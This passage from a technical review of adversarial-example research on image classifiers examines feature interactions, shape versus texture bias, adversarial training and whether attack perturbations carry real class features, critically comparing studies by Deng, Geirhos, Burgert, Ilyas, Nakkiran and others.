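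A network can have many high-order interactions on a sample and still classify it correctly. Some confusing samples received high confidence because they also had many low-order interactions that did not cancel. Conversely, some images with a high loss had few interactions of any kind.

### Defining "spurious" without a visual cue

"Spurious" could be defined as failing to generalise, without reference to shape or texture. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, propose a way to test each interaction separately. They train a second network, the baseline, on the test images. An interaction in the original network generalises if the same patches in the same image have an effect in the baseline that exceeds a threshold and has the same sign. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a red patch and a long beak together add 1.2 to the original network's score for "flamingo". The interaction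 generalises if its value in the baseline is +0.4, but not if it is +0.05 or −0.4.

He and colleagues use this test to divide training into three phases. The network first loses many useless interactions and learns a few simple ones that generalise. It then learns more complex interactions that generalise less well, and test loss improves more slowly. In the last phase, most new interactions are complex and fail the test, while the gap between training and test loss grows. They call these interactions the direct cause of the gap, but growing together does not establish that one causes the other.

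The test has two weaknesses even on clean images. Networks that start from different weights can learn different interactions, as the work on confusing samples suggests, so an interaction missing from the baseline may still be useful. An interaction can also pass because the training and test sets share a bias. If mergansers appear on water in both, the combination of bird and sea will pass, though it may fail on a photograph of a merganser on land.

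If an adversarial perturbation also fools the baseline, its harmful interactions may have the same sign in both networks and so count as generalising. Comparing the attacked image in the original network with the clean image in the baseline could avoid this. An interaction would then count as spurious if it lowered the true class's score in the attacked image and was absent, or had the opposite sign, in the clean one. Using several baselines would reduce the influence of their starting weights.

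"Spurious" can therefore be defined without a visual cue, if the definition states which images and class to use. This definition would cover useless and harmful interactions in attacked images, as Sumiyasu and colleagues intend. Testing whether these interactions consist of global shapes and textures would then require a separate experiment.

### Networks trained towards chosen orders

Strong high-order interactions are normal in clean images, so their presence in an attacked image proves little. Deng and colleagues call the weakness of middle orders, described earlier, a bottleneck. In their 2025 paper, they found it in image classifiers, language models and networks for three-dimensional point clouds. It appeared within the first ten passes through the training data. The spindle is compatible with the bottleneck because it adds up the strength of all sets of a given size, while the bottleneck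 appears after averaging each pair over many contexts, where positive and negative effects can cancel.

To train networks towards chosen orders, Deng and colleagues compare a random set of patches, S1, with a larger set, S2, that contains it. If r1 and r2 are the shares of the image in the two sets, the signal is

f(S2) − (r2 / r1) × f(S1)

Suppose a network has no interactions and a fully masked image scores 0. If the full image scores 10, images showing half the patches score 5 on average, and the signal is 10 − 2 × 5 = 0. Any average other than 5 must come from interactions. The researchers calculate this signal for every class. One extra loss term trains the network to classify correctly from the signals alone, which strengthens the chosen interactions. Another trains it to make the predictions from these signals as uncertain as possible, which weakens them.

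The signal does not isolate a range of orders exactly. To weaken high orders, Deng and colleagues set r1 to 0.7 and r2 to 1. With ten input variables, their formula gives a fifth of the total weight to orders 7 and 8 and three fifths to orders 0 to 5. The measured strengths still fell mainly in the intended range.

The table shows results for VGG-16 on images. The accuracies come from the earlier paper by Deng and colleagues and the losses from the later one, which does not include losses for middle orders. The loss gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

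| Training favours | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Tiny ImageNet | Training loss, Tiny ImageNet | Loss gap, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low orders | 90.0% | 55.6% | 0.226 | 1.75 |
| Middle orders | 90.3% | 55.8% | – | – |
| No particular order | 90.5% | 56.2% | 0.006 | 2.98 |
| High orders | 90.8% | 55.4% | 0.011 | 3.35 |

The losses fit the idea that high-order interactions generalise poorly, but the accuracies do not. If these interactions were mostly useless on new images, a network trained to rely on them should make more mistakes, but VGG-16 was about equally accurate in all four versions. The loss gap can grow without new mistakes because loss penalises confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer has a loss of 2.3 if the true class has a probability of 0.1, and 4.6 if it has a probability of 0.01. High-order interactions may therefore make a network overconfident while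 still helping it classify new images, so one cannot simply equate them with spurious cooperation.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether networks that favour high-order interactions use more of an object's overall structure. They masked image patches either at random or only around the edges, leaving the centre intact. Networks that favoured high orders did much better with an intact centre, while those that favoured low orders did about as well, or better, with random masking. This seems to support the link between high orders and global shape.

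The training method could produce much of this difference by itself. To weaken low-order interactions, it trains the network to give uncertain predictions when only a random half of the patches is visible. A network trained this way should do badly on randomly masked images, whatever it has learned about objects. Leaving the centre intact also preserves the outline and surface pattern of whatever is there, so the test cannot distinguish shape from texture.

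### Attacks on the order-controlled networks

The robustness test in the 2025 paper used PGD attacks on two tabular datasets. In Census, the network predicts a person's income from 12 facts about them. In Commercial, it uses 10 measurements of a piece of television news footage to predict whether the footage is an advertisement. The networks had five or eight fully connected layers. The attacker could change each value by up to 0.6 in Census and 0.2 in Commercial. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

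| Training favours | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low orders | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| No particular order | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
| Middle orders | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| High orders | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

The ranking is the same in all four columns. Accuracy falls steeply towards high orders on Census but by only about 8 percentage points on Commercial. None of the networks is robust in absolute terms, since even the best result, 44.65%, is below the 50% expected from random guessing on these two-class tasks.

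Deng and colleagues conclude that vulnerability comes mainly from high-order interactions. But the extra loss terms also changed how closely the networks fitted the training data. On both tabular datasets, networks that favoured high orders fitted it almost perfectly, while those that favoured low orders fitted it less closely. A less confident network with a smoother response may resist attacks for that reason alone. Comparing each version with an ordinary network whose training stopped at the same loss would help separate the two explanations.

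It is also unclear exactly how the researchers trained the high-order networks. The 2025 paper describes a loss that only weakens orders up to 0.5n. The earlier paper gives the same accuracies for networks trained with a second loss that also strengthened orders from 0.6n upwards. The figures for ordinary and high-order networks are therefore not an independent replication of the earlier result, and only the low-order and middle-order figures are new.

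The results have limited relevance to images. In a table with 10 variables, a high-order interaction depends on 7 or 8 other variables, each a single number with a fixed meaning. In a photograph divided into 256 patches, it depends on more than 200 patches, each with hundreds of colour values and content that changes between pictures. The tables have no outlines, surfaces or neighbouring patches, and the networks have no convolutional filters. In the earlier paper, Deng and colleagues note that high-order interactions are stronger on tabular data than on images, perhaps because classifying images usually depends on low-order ones. Weakening high-order interactions might therefore have less effect on an image classifier.

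The ranking agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that attacks on standard convolutional networks mainly change high-order interactions. This agreement makes a general link between high orders and vulnerability more plausible, but it cannot show that shape or texture plays any part. Deng and colleagues had already trained AlexNet and VGG-16 to favour low or high orders on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Attacking those networks would test the link on images, especially if each were compared with an ordinary network of similar training loss.

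## Shape and texture experiments on standard and adversarially trained networks

The idea that attacks replace useful cooperation with spurious global patterns depends on the assumption that a standard network relies mainly on local features in clean images. Researchers have tested which features networks use by changing the shape or texture in a photograph and checking whether the network's label changes.

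### The cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested images that showed shape alone. They made silhouettes and edge drawings from 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories, such as "cat", "car" and "bottle". Four convolutional networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was wider for the drawings. But networks often fail on images that look unlike their training photographs, so these failures do not prove that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

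The researchers therefore made 1,280 images, most of which combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant" for an image of a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of the 16 categories.

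Shape preference is the percentage of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network that gives 300 shape answers, 700 texture answers and 200 others has a shape preference of 300/1,000, or 30%. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The preference depended on the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape preference rose to 81%. They also tested BagNets, networks that can only combine evidence from small, separate squares of the image. A BagNet with squares 9 pixels wide had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When both networks were trained and tested on repainted photographs, the BagNet scored 10.0% and ResNet-50 scored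 79.0%. Tiny patterns are therefore enough to classify many ordinary photographs but few repainted ones.

In this study, "texture" means any pattern whose statistics are the same across the image, so a picture filled with bottles counts as a bottle texture. A network that recognises one bottle in that picture is using local shape, but the test counts this as a preference for texture.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

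Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this ambiguity distorted the result. They add that style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture filled more of the image than the shape did. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have made them more likely to choose the shape.

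Their own test removes one feature and measures how much accuracy remains. They used 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles, each about 75 pixels wide. To disrupt local shape, they shuffled a 6-by-6 grid with tiles about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people took the same test and saw only one version of each photograph. The table gives accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

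| Feature suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXtV2 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 92.4% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 64.7% | 71.3% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 90.6% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 94.1% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained with a modern recipe, kept only 24.0% of its accuracy without local shape, so training does not fully explain how much a network depends on it.

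The comparison between local shape and texture is weaker than it appears in the table because the tile shuffling and the bilateral filter differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape information in an image, while the filter left 52% of the texture. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape might have done far more damage. The same imbalance affects their check on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, in which 88% depended more on local shape than on texture.

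Both shuffled versions destroy the object's outline, but a basic ResNet-50 still works with 75-pixel tiles and fails with 37-pixel ones. It seems to rely on patterns that fit inside the larger tiles but not the smaller ones. Part of the difference may come from artificial edges, since the 6-by-6 grid of smaller tiles has two and a half times the total length of internal borders. People keep 76.3% of their accuracy despite the same borders, though they may be better at ignoring them.

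### Showing each cue separately

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether the images in the 2018 test contain two recognisable cues. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Most answers matched neither cue, and the usual score ignores them.

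Kim and colleagues therefore built a set of 6,000 images that each show one cue. Ten categories, including clocks and hourglasses, test shape, and ten others, including strawberries and brain coral, test texture. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. A network's score for each cue is the average, across images, of 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct class. If a network ranks the correct class first, second and fourth on three images, its score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

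Dividing the texture score by the sum of both scores gives the network's texture preference. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, nearly even, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This result supports the objection to the claim of a strong texture bias, but it measures something different from the original test, because a network that recognises clocks by shape and strawberries by texture may still classify by texture when the two disagree.

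The new test also combines outlines and distinctive parts under "shape", so it cannot separate global from local shape. Kim and colleagues criticise the suppression study for neglecting fine texture and for using ratios. The first criticism is consistent with the weak texture filter. The second is less convincing because Burgert and colleagues also report each network's accuracy on the original photographs.

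### Local patterns in standard networks

The three studies disagree about texture, but none shows that a standard convolutional network depends heavily on global shape. The shuffling results are the most direct evidence that it doesn't. Whether the local patterns it uses count as shape or texture depends partly on how those terms are defined, since a row of bottle necks could be either.

This supports the assumption about clean images, but not the treatment of high-order interactions as global. A 37-pixel tile covers about seven of the 256 patches used to measure interactions. By the earlier calculation, an effect that needs all seven would appear at about 3% of its full strength in pairwise interactions of order 127 and about 80% at order 243. Local shapes like those networks use could therefore produce mostly high-order interactions.

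It also makes global shape a less obvious route for an attack, because a perturbation that worked by creating global shapes would have to exploit patterns that contribute little to the network's correct answers. Such an attack is possible, since a network may respond to patterns that rarely matter in ordinary photographs, but evidence from attacked images is needed to show that it happens.

### Shape preference after adversarial training

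*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compares standard and adversarially trained versions of three convolutional networks. The adversarial training used perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 3, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation at this limit typically changes each value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 57.9%, but raised its accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 36.1%.

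The first column below gives shape preference on the 2018 cue-conflict images. The other columns give accuracy on altered ImageNet photographs. These include only photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly before they were altered. For the scrambled images, the researchers shuffled tiles in 2-by-2, 4-by-4 and 8-by-8 grids and averaged the results.

| Network | Training | Shape preference | Scrambled | Repainted | Black and white | Silhouette |
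|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | standard | 26.4% | 34.6% | 6.3% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet | adversarial | 65.3% | 16.9% | 9.1% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet | standard | 25.1% | 49.7% | 13.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet | adversarial | 65.6% | 31.2% | 12.5% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 22.2% | 58.0% | 10.7% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 70.4% | 34.5% | 15.6% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

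Adversarial training raised average shape preference from 24.6% to 67.1%. The adversarially trained networks also lost more accuracy when the tiles were moved and usually did better on texture-free images. Chen and colleagues describe this improvement as consistent, but GoogLeNet did slightly worse on repainted images after adversarial training.

General fragility would explain the drop on scrambled images, but not the gains on silhouettes and black-and-white images. The results therefore point to a real change in which features the networks use. The change is limited, since even the best network recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes. The scrambled-image results are also averaged over three grids, so they don't show whether the networks had come to depend on whole outlines or on parts that fit inside the larger tiles.

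The 2026 critique casts doubt on the shape-preference column. Kim and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. Their shape preference was significantly stronger than a baseline network's on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.00005) but did not differ significantly from it on the new images (p = 0.489).

Kim and colleagues count this as a success for their test because they expected adversarial training to leave shape preference unchanged. That reasoning is circular if the effect of adversarial training is what is in dispute. A high p-value also does not prove that there was no effect. The scrambled images and silhouettes in the 2020 study avoid the problems of style transfer and still show a difference.

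They also found that, across many networks, accuracy on the shape category of cue-conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. A high shape preference may therefore mean that a network responds to local contours and makes little use of the whole outline.

### Simpler features inside the network

Chen and colleagues also measured the roughness of the networks' filters as total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Adversarial training lowered the average from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but raised it slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20. When the researchers added random noise to photographs, the first-layer outputs of the adversarially trained AlexNet stayed almost as smooth as before, while those of the standard version became rougher. Smooth filters average out rapid changes between neighbouring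 pixels, so a fine-grained perturbation has less effect on later layers.

To find out what each channel (the output of one filter over the whole image) detects, the researchers compared the regions where it was active with regions that people had labelled. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, but reduced object detectors by 20% and part detectors by 26%. After adversarial training, each AlexNet channel responded to about 22 labelled concepts instead of 26.

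The adversarially trained AlexNet relies more on shape than the standard one, even though it has more texture detectors. To find out why, Chen and colleagues switched off one channel at a time and counted how many cue-conflict images changed label. In the standard network, texture channels mattered almost twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers, while in the adversarially trained network they mattered about equally for both.

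A channel labelled as a texture detector can also respond to shape. One channel in the standard AlexNet was labelled "spiralled" but responded to circular objects such as wheels and clocks. Switching it off changed 18 answers based on shape and 22 based on texture. Channels like this could help a network recognise an object from its local contours without any channel detecting the whole outline.

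### Consistent low-order interactions

Ren and colleagues reach a similar view by measuring interactions. Earlier studies had concluded that adversarial training teaches networks more about the shape of the foreground object. Ren and colleagues revise this conclusion, arguing that the networks gain class-specific low-order interactions, which usually represent local shapes.

They base the revision on disentanglement (D), the measure of consistency that Cheng and colleagues used to compare filter sizes. For a pair of patches, D is 1 if the interaction has the same sign in every context, and close to 0 if positive and negative values cancel out. Averaged over pairs and images, D was higher in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones, especially at low orders.

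Ren and colleagues suggest that this protects high-order interactions, which they regard as built from low-order ones. In a standard network, patches of a peacock's body and the garden behind it may produce general-purpose features that also occur in photographs of bicycles. An attacker can combine these into a large pattern that supports "bicycle". If the low-order features are specific to peacocks, they are hard to combine into a bicycle pattern, so the attacker has to change the features first. This would explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks do more of their damage at low orders.

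The explanation is plausible, but D only measures how consistently a pair affects the score of a single class. The same pair might affect the scores of several similar birds just as consistently, so D does not show whether a feature belongs to one class. D also ignores the sign of the effect. In the invented attack B, patches 1 and 2 had an interaction of −6 in every context, so D would be 1 even though the interaction was always harmful.

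A smoother network could have a higher D without having learned anything more specific. If a network's output depended only on single patches and fixed effects of pairs, each pair would have the same interaction in every context, and D would be 1 for every pair that interacted. Chen and colleagues found simpler features, which makes this a serious alternative explanation.

D is also exactly 1 at the lowest and highest orders, because only one context exists there. At other orders, sampling keeps D above zero. If 100 sampled contexts have random effects that average zero, D will be about 0.1.

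The measurements do not establish that the features are local shapes, since a low-order interaction can just as well involve a colour or a small piece of texture. Ren and colleagues rely on the same link between order and visual content as the claim about spurious cooperation does. The 2020 study gives some independent support for a shift towards simple local features, though its channel labels mostly indicate colour and texture.

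Targeted attacks could test the account of the peacock and the bicycle. If class-specific features protect the network, adversarial training should make it much harder to get a peacock classified as a bicycle, while getting it classified as another bird should remain relatively easy. If smoothness explains the protection, both attacks should become harder to a similar degree. The test would have to allow for similar classes being easier to confuse in any network.

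### Images that only the network recognises

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies the reverse of an ordinary attack. The attacker changes an image so heavily that people can no longer recognize the object, while the network keeps the correct label. At each step, the attacker moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss for the true class. If the image's L2 distance from the original is below a set minimum, the attacker moves it further away until it reaches that minimum.

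The main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The network still labelled every image correctly, with close to 100% confidence, even at a distance of 16, which is a typical change of 74 levels in each colour value. The table shows how the images changed and how well five people and another convolutional network, VGG-11, could still recognise them.

| Minimum L2 distance | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
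|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture similarity | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Edge preservation | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy, people | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| Accuracy, VGG-11 | – | 96.5% | 80% | 64% | 48.5% |

Texture similarity compares how often different grey levels occur next to each other in the two images. Edge preservation measures how well the images' edges coincide. Borji concludes that the perturbation destroys texture far faster than shape.

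The two scores are on different scales, and random overlap can inflate the edge score. If edges cover 30% of the pixels in both images but fall in unrelated places, the edge score is still about 0.30. The value of 0.31 at the largest distance may therefore mean that little edge structure survives. Any fine noise would also disturb the grey levels of neighbouring pixels, so the sharp drop in texture similarity may not be specific to this attack.

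The surviving edges do not seem to explain why the network still assigns the same label. A network trained to classify images from their edges alone dropped from 60% to 10.5% accuracy, close to chance (10%). A vision transformer, which Borji expected to make better use of shape, retained less of its accuracy than VGG-11 on images made with ResNet-18.

The network is more likely responding to patterns that the perturbation adds. The attacker lowers the loss at every step, which strengthens evidence for the true class. These patterns are largely specific to the network used to make them. When Borji made the images with VGG-11 instead, ResNet-18 recognised only 23% of them. VGG-16 recognised about 10% of ImageNet photographs altered for ResNet-152.

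The human evidence comes from a pilot with only 12 to 40 answers at each distance, but the fall from 88% to 8% is too large to be chance. It is less clear whether the structure of the perturbation matters to people. At an L2 distance of 16, VGG-11 recognised 48.5% of the attacked images but only 14.5% of images with random noise of the same size, while people did about equally badly on both.

The perturbations in these images differ from ordinary attacks in size and purpose. An ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255 can move an image by an L2 distance of at most 1.74, well below the distance of 5 at which texture similarity reaches zero. Its purpose is to raise the loss for the true class, and it leaves the object easy for people to see. The collapse in texture therefore cannot be assumed to occur in the photographs in which Sumiyasu and colleagues measured cooperation.

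The experiment shows that a perturbation can give a class strong support without any shape or texture that people recognise as belonging to that class. An ordinary attack might do the same for a wrong class on a smaller scale. That would make it more plausible that attacks create new cooperation between features, but it would not justify calling the result global shape.

Adversarial training gave no protection in these experiments. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 45% accuracy under ordinary attack still gave every heavily altered image the same label as before the alteration. Such a network may learn something about shape, but it does not need a recognisable shape to classify an image confidently.

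### Human-like networks and resistance to attack

If global or local shape protects a network, networks that process images more like people do might be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* with 118 image classifiers and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, which compares networks with brain recordings and human behaviour and also tests them on difficult images. They attacked each classifier with AutoAttack at epsilons of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

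Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest epsilon and had no significant relation to robustness at the larger ones. The average score on difficult images explained up to 27%.

Some individual benchmarks were much better predictors, and cue-conflict tests were among the strongest. These tests give higher scores for choosing shape, so the positive correlation means that networks which chose shape more often resisted attacks better, although Hoak and colleagues in places describe the tests as measures of a preference for texture. Two other strong predictors measure how similar networks are to the brain in their responses to images of natural textures, which does not show whether the networks prefer texture to shape.

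The correlation does not establish that shape preference makes a network robust. Adversarial training raises both robustness and the cue-conflict score, so any adversarially trained networks in the collection would strengthen the correlation even if shape preference had no effect on robustness. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that the cue-conflict score may partly reflect something other than shape. A better test of cause and effect would be to measure how well networks trained on repainted photographs resist AutoAttack, because that training raises shape preference without using attacks.

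### Testing the cues in attacked images

The correlation found by Hoak and colleagues and the results of adversarial training suggest that networks that respond more strongly to shape are harder to fool. This is some evidence against the claim that attacks work by creating global shapes, since such attacks might be expected to fool these networks more easily. However, adversarial training also teaches a network to ignore small perturbations directly, so its effect on shape cannot be isolated.

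The suppression method could test the claim on attacked images. An experimenter could attack a photograph, cut it into nine large tiles, shuffle them and check whether the network still gives the wrong label. Because the filters respond to a pattern the same way wherever it appears, harmful local patterns should mostly survive inside the tiles, but harmful global shapes should not. If the wrong label disappeared while clean photographs shuffled the same way kept their correct labels, the result would be the first direct support for the claim about global patterns.

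Such a result would still need a control, because shuffling also separates parts of the perturbation that the attacker computed together. The experimenter could shuffle the photograph first, removing its global shape, and then compute a new attack on it. If that attack worked equally well and produced the same strongly negative high-order interactions, global shape could not be necessary for those interactions.

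Texture is harder to test this way. A bilateral filter would smooth away much of the perturbation along with the texture, so if the network returned to the correct label, it would be unclear whether the texture or the perturbation had caused the error.

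## Whether perturbations carry real class features

The cooperation in an attacked image could be "spurious" because it lowers the true class's score, because it relies on a pattern that predicts nothing in ordinary photographs, or because people see no meaning in the pattern. Cooperation can be spurious in one of these senses but not another. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives the example of a photograph of a dog that an attacker perturbs towards "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue background, so the perturbation may make the picture slightly bluer. The tint lowers the score for "dog", but blue does help predict planes in ordinary photographs. Measuring only the true class's score, as Sumiyasu and colleagues did, would detect the lower "dog" score but would not show that the tint is a meaningful feature of planes.

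### Predictive patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because they learn from clues like this one. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero.

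Suppose a network must tell cats from dogs. A feature that responds to whiskers has an average of 0.7, and the attacker can lower it by 0.1, so it remains useful at 0.6. A faint pattern in the fur has an average of 0.3, but the attacker can lower it by 0.8, to −0.5, so that it points to the wrong animal.

Standard training does not distinguish between the two features, because both help predict the label. Even very weak features matter in large numbers. If 100 independent features are each normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, one alone predicts the right class 54% of the time, while their sum predicts it 84% of the time. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.2 cuts the accuracy of the sum to 16%. None of this requires cooperation between features, as with the earlier classifier that only adds up its inputs.

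### Training on mislabelled images

To find out whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on attacked images with the wrong labels:

1. They trained a standard network on clean images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They replaced the image's label with the target class.
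4. They trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels.
5. They tested the new network on clean images with the correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers limited the perturbations to an L2 norm of 0.5, which typically changes each colour value by about 2 levels out of 255. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They chose each target label at random in one version and used a fixed rule in the other, so that all images of one class received the same wrong label. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine animal classes.

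| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The new networks therefore learned something about real cats from images of other things labelled "cat". If the perturbations had only erased evidence for the original class, nothing in the randomly relabelled images would have distinguished one target from another. The perturbations must have added evidence for the target class that also occurs in clean photographs.

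The random version does not fully exclude robust features, because they can leak into the perturbation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which the attacker can shift by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature agrees with the label no more often than it disagrees. Shifting the feature by 0.1 towards each image's new label raises the average agreement from 0 to 0.1, which a network can learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

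Under the fixed rule, the robust feature can no longer explain the network's accuracy. If every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the attack changes the robust feature's agreement with the new label only from −1 (full disagreement) to −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would get almost every clean image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from features that the perturbation did reverse.

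Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it cannot be copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. It could be copying the features, but copied features would help on clean images only if they predicted the correct labels there.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the result on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

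In these experiments the attacker aimed at a chosen class, whereas Sumiyasu and colleagues used an untargeted attack, which only pushes the image away from its true class. An untargeted attack may erase more of the true class's features and add fewer features of another class. Still, Ren and colleagues measured a rise in interactions for the wrong class after untargeted attacks, as one would expect if those perturbations also contained features of the wrong class.

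### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran built perturbations that fool a network without containing any useful features. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different starting weights. At each step of the attack, he lowered both the first network's loss for the target class and the other ten networks' average loss for the true class, so that the perturbation would fool the first network while the others still predicted the correct label.

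He then repeated the training experiment, giving each class the label of the next. The table compares his perturbations with ordinary PGD, using an epsilon of 8/255 for the L-infinity attacks and 2.5 for the L2 attacks. "Correct class" is the new network's accuracy on clean images. "Next class" is how often it assigned a clean image to the class after the correct one, as it would if it had learned from the visible objects and their wrong labels.

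| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost as often as PGD did, but they hardly ever fooled a new network, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the target class. He concludes that ordinary PGD finds features, while "bugs are abundant as well". He uses "bug" to mean a quirk of one trained network that does not reflect anything in the data.

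His method may overstate the case. Lowering the other networks' loss for the true class can add faint patterns of that class to the image, and the fixed rule pairs those patterns with the wrong label. The low accuracy could then come from these misleading patterns. Crawford and colleagues ran the same test with random targets, so that patterns of the original class had no consistent relation to the new label. The new network reached 11.3% accuracy, barely above chance, so these perturbations seem to contain almost nothing that predicts the target.

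Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable when the data contain no fragile features. He generated entirely black or entirely white images, added slight noise to the pixels, and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 images, including the mislabelled ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data and became vulnerable by fitting the wrong labels.

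Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant to claim only that many perturbations rely on useful features, and that fixing bugs will therefore not make networks robust. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transfer to other networks nor help train new ones, which strengthens the link between transfer and usefulness for training. In their own experiments, architectures that learned better from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with perturbations from the original network.

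They also say that networks trained under the fixed rule learn more from the perturbations than from the visible objects, but this part of their reply is less secure because the result evidently depends on the type of attack. In Nakkiran's test with ordinary PGD, the claim held for the L2 attack (33.2% to 27.3%), but the L-infinity attack gave the opposite result (23.7% to 40.4%).

### How often attacks rely on shared features

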